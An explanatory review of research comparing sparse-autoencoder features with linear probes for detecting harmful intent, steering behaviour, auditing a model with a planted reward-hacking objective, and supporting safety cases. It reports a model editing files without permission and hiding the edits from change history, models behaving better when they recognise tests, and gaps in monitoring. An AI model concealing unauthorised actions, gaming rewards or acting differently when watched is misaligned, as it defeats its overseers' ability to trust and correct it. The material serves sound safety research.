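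The linear probe was nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts, and no single feature matched it. Smith and colleagues had expected features to do better here, because a classifier limited to a few readable features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples than a probe that reads the whole activation. Classifiers that used several features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap without closing it. Even a full probe did slightly worse on the reconstruction than on the original activation, so some of the loss came from the reconstruction error.

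The features did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting them. Smith and colleagues fixed this flaw before comparing the methods. The fix also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the features contributed.

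They concluded that current SAEs don't find the concepts this task needs, and they lowered the priority of SAE research. They could not tell whether the SAE had missed a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe was combining many other concepts.

### The same comparison on 113 tasks

A single task might suit SAEs badly, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then picked again with SAE classifiers among the options. If the features help, the second pick should do better on the test data. This imitates a person who can use any tool but has to choose one before seeing the test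 results.

With plenty of training data, the second procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour readable features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels at random. The SAE classifiers did not improve average performance under any of these conditions. The SAE classifiers often did worse than a linear probe when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts.

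One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On French translations of the same prompts it scored 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase. The label "mentions of living rooms" doesn't indicate that the feature misses the phrase in French. A safety check that relied on a similar feature for dangerous requests could miss the same request in another language.

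Apparent successes for features also depended on weak baselines. Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for features in detecting biology-related misuse, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method, the share of tasks on which an SAE classifier won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information from several tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, the gains from SAEs disappeared each time the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

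A feature for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. When three language models voted on 1,000 of its sentences, the result differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. An ordinary probe could also pick out sentences with suspect labels.

### What a better baseline refutes

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, doubts that these experiments test SAEs at all. Even an SAE that split every activation perfectly into readable concepts might not make a better classifier than a probe, so a poor classifier doesn't show that the SAE is poor. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might help only a little with such tasks, and they present their work as one data point rather than a final judgement on SAEs.

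A reader of the DeepMind post raised the related objection that the labelled examples define what people mean by harmful intent, and a model's own concept may be slightly different. A probe trained on the labels will fit the human concept, while a feature closer to the model's concept might better predict what the model does. A fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse.

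Marks would look for an advantage of SAEs over probes in cases where nobody can collect examples that isolate the concept being studied. For example, a model might be giving either the answer it represents as true or the answer its user expects. If the two answers are the same in nearly all the available data, no set of labels can train a probe to separate them, but an SAE might still have a feature for each.

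Marks and his colleagues had tried something similar with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features related to gender without using any gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but he does not accept that this refutes the argument. Another commenter asked whether the situation would arise often, since people could spend their interpretability effort on creating the missing data instead.

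Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and also worked on the comparison over 113 tasks, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so failing to do so counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He had changed his mind because several other applications had also failed and problems such as absorption and missing features had come to light, not because of one experiment. He thinks the most interesting uses of SAEs are discovery and suggesting hypotheses.

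The two positions are closer than they sound. The evidence favours a probe when people know what they are looking for and have examples of it. If they don't know what to look for, they have no examples to train a probe on, but a long list of labelled features at least gives them somewhere to start.

### Whether readable features control behaviour

A feature can indicate a behaviour without causing it. Developers who want to prevent the behaviour by turning the feature down need to know that doing so has the expected effect.

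In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs for three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They used a language model's descriptions to score how readable each SAE's features were. They also scored steering, which means strengthening a feature while the model writes. A judge rated whether the text included the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

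To compare the two scores, they used Kendall's rank coefficient, which looks at every pair of SAEs and asks whether the more readable one also steers better. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.30, so the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Wang and colleagues then repeated the calculation within groups of SAEs that had something in common:

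| Held constant | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Language model | 0.33 |
| SAE design | 0.26 |
| Number of active features | 0.17 |

With the number of active features held constant, the uncertainty range for the relationship between the two scores includes zero. Some of the overall relationship may therefore exist only because sparser SAEs tend to do better on both.

In a further test, keeping only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method, but the relationship between steering and readability disappeared. A good readability score is therefore little reason to expect that turning a feature down will stop the behaviour its label describes. All these scores are averages for whole SAEs, though, so they don't show that any particular label is misleading.

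Better selection can make features more useful for steering. On AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, SAEs steered models less well than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features by matching their activity to the tags on posts from question-and-answer forums, discarded those with little effect on the output, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. The chosen features then did almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. The method needs labelled text, however, which removes much of the difference between an SAE and a probe.

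Even a fair-looking comparison can give the wrong answer. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied features connected with whether a model refuses harmful requests. People have hoped that such features would control refusals more precisely than a single direction in the activations, so that a change of the same size would have more effect. This seemed to be true in Gemma 2 9B. With the total size of the change held constant, the percentage of test prompts affected was 7 to 10 points higher when altering the features than when altering the single direction.

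However, the apparent precision of the features came from the way the comparison was set up. The researchers had changed the features at one layer but spread the change along the single direction over all the layers. When they also held the layer constant, the features affected 3 to 29 percentage points fewer prompts than the single direction. When they restricted the direction to the space spanned by the chosen features, the features still affected 1 to 20 points fewer.

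In Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Gemma model, the features did much better than the spread-out direction, but Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the fairer comparison there. They also found that changing any one feature affected at most 4% of prompts, so refusal in this model evidently doesn't depend on a single feature that a developer could find and monitor.

### An audit with a planted objective

Marks also worked on the best-known trial of using features to investigate a model. In 2025, he and others at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it using SAE features, behavioural tests and analysis of the training data. Anthropic presented the exercise as a proof of concept for such audits.

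This is better evidence for features than a high score for labels, because the investigators were looking for something they could not have described in advance. But Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, was also a good way to solve the task. He concluded that understanding a model's training data without looking inside the model was easier than he had realised. This helps auditors who have the training data, although outsiders seldom do.

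An audit of this kind also has a known answer. The researchers could tell that three teams had succeeded because they had planted the objective themselves. If a team audits an ordinary model and finds nothing, nobody can check whether it missed something. An objective that arises by accident in training may also leave fewer traces than a planted one, for example because no documents in the training data describe it.

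### Features in system cards

Anthropic now uses features to assess its own models and publishes the assessments in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. One use addresses the problem that a model may behave better in a behavioural test if it recognises that it is being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated and then measured its behaviour again, including in scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct.

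If behaviour gets worse after the suppression, the earlier results depended partly on the model recognising the test. If behaviour stays the same, that is some reassurance, but the model might still recognise tests through a representation that the researchers didn't suppress. Suppressing the wrong representation could also change behaviour for unrelated reasons, as any large change to the activations can.

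The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes features and attribution graphs as practical tools that Anthropic experimented with in its alignment assessment. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and estimated which features most affected its outputs. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, lists feature labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

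In one episode, Mythos Preview found a way to edit files without permission and made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. The model's actions already showed the misconduct, but the features added evidence about how it was representing those actions. This evidence helps to distinguish deliberate concealment from a technical accident, though it does not establish intent by itself.

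Anthropic did not conclude from such findings that the model was unsafe, and it did not treat the feature checks as proof of safety. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the card for a later model, quotes Anthropic's overall judgement that the alignment risk was "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The reviewer believes the risk is rising because model capabilities are improving faster than alignment methods, and that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this.

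*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another review, examines what the assessment could have missed. Monitoring a model's written reasoning cannot catch reasoning the model never writes down. The model may recognise tests more often than the assessment suggests. Most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The review argues that some conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

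Features could in principle help with the first two problems, because they don't depend on what the model writes. The third problem still applies if models from the same family write the feature labels. Features also have other problems, such as missing features and misleading labels.

### Three views of the research programme

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the goal that interpretability should be able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He compares the aim to a brain scan, which could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power even if a model's answers gave no sign of it. A clean scan would be good evidence that a model lacks such problems only if the method rarely missed them. The published uses of features provide examples of discoveries but no measured rate of misses for deployed models.

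Nanda doesn't expect interpretability, or any other current method, to detect deception reliably in a highly capable model. He argues for several imperfect layers of defence, with interpretability as one of them. On this view, features are worth using even if they are incomplete, as long as they sometimes catch what the other layers miss and work better than a simpler method that could serve the same purpose. This is why he emphasises comparison with baselines.

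Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has criticised the field since 2023 for presenting attractive explanations of selected examples instead of showing that its tools solve practical problems better than the alternatives. He made a similar complaint about *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and worried that publicity for such results would lead people to overestimate their contribution to safety. The later comparisons with probes largely support his demand for competitive tests. The audit is a partial answer to his criticism because it gave investigators a practical problem, but the success of semantic search weakens that answer.

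Marks thinks interpretability can be worth a lot without being nearly complete. If it is ever going to be useful, he thinks, vague and approximate versions should already be useful now. That may well be true for investigation, but it is harder to accept for reassurance, because there the method's value depends on what it misses.

### Features in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the claim might be that a model working under certain restrictions is unlikely to sabotage its developer's software. The developer would break this claim into parts and support them with behavioural tests, limits on what the model can access, monitoring of its actions and checks of its features.

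Features are most useful when they support a narrow part of a safety case that the other evidence leaves open. Behavioural tests can't easily show that a model would behave as well if it didn't recognise that it was being tested, so experiments that suppress its representations of being tested are useful here. The safety case would have to include an assessment of how well the suppression worked and what would happen if it had failed.

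It would also have to treat positive and negative findings differently. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a model has a hidden harmful objective and $E$ the result of a feature check. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models like this one have such an objective. The check raises an alarm for 60% of the models that have one and 2% of those that don't. An alarm multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.02 = 30 and raises the probability from 10% to 77%. A clean result multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, and lowers the probability only to 4.3%.

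A clean result would count as strongly as the alarm only if the check missed no more than about 3.3% of harmful objectives. By the $3/n$ rule, to show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test the check on about 90 models with known harmful objectives and find no misses. They would have to build those models, and the measured miss rate might not apply to objectives that arise in other ways.

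An alarm is strong evidence only if false alarms are rare. If the check gave a false alarm for 30% of harmless models instead of 2%, an alarm would raise the probability that a model is harmful from 10% to only 18%.

People can investigate an alarm by changing the feature to see whether the behaviour changes, searching the training data for a cause, or using the feature's label to design a prompt on which the model misbehaves openly. If they get the model to misbehave, that is evidence regardless of whether the feature was one of the model's own units or the dictionary was complete. They can't follow up a clean result in a similar way, because confirming that nothing is there would require a complete list of features and an account of how they combine, and nobody has these.

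A safety case is also stronger when its checks fail independently. If three checks each miss 30% of harmful objectives and their misses are independent, only 2.7% of those objectives get past all three. If the same cause defeats every check, 30% could get past. A probe and an SAE that read the same layer are likely to miss some of the same problems, as are a behavioural test and a monitor that rely on the same judge model. A feature check adds most when it can catch problems that leave no sign in the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by planting such problems in models and counting how many only the feature check finds.
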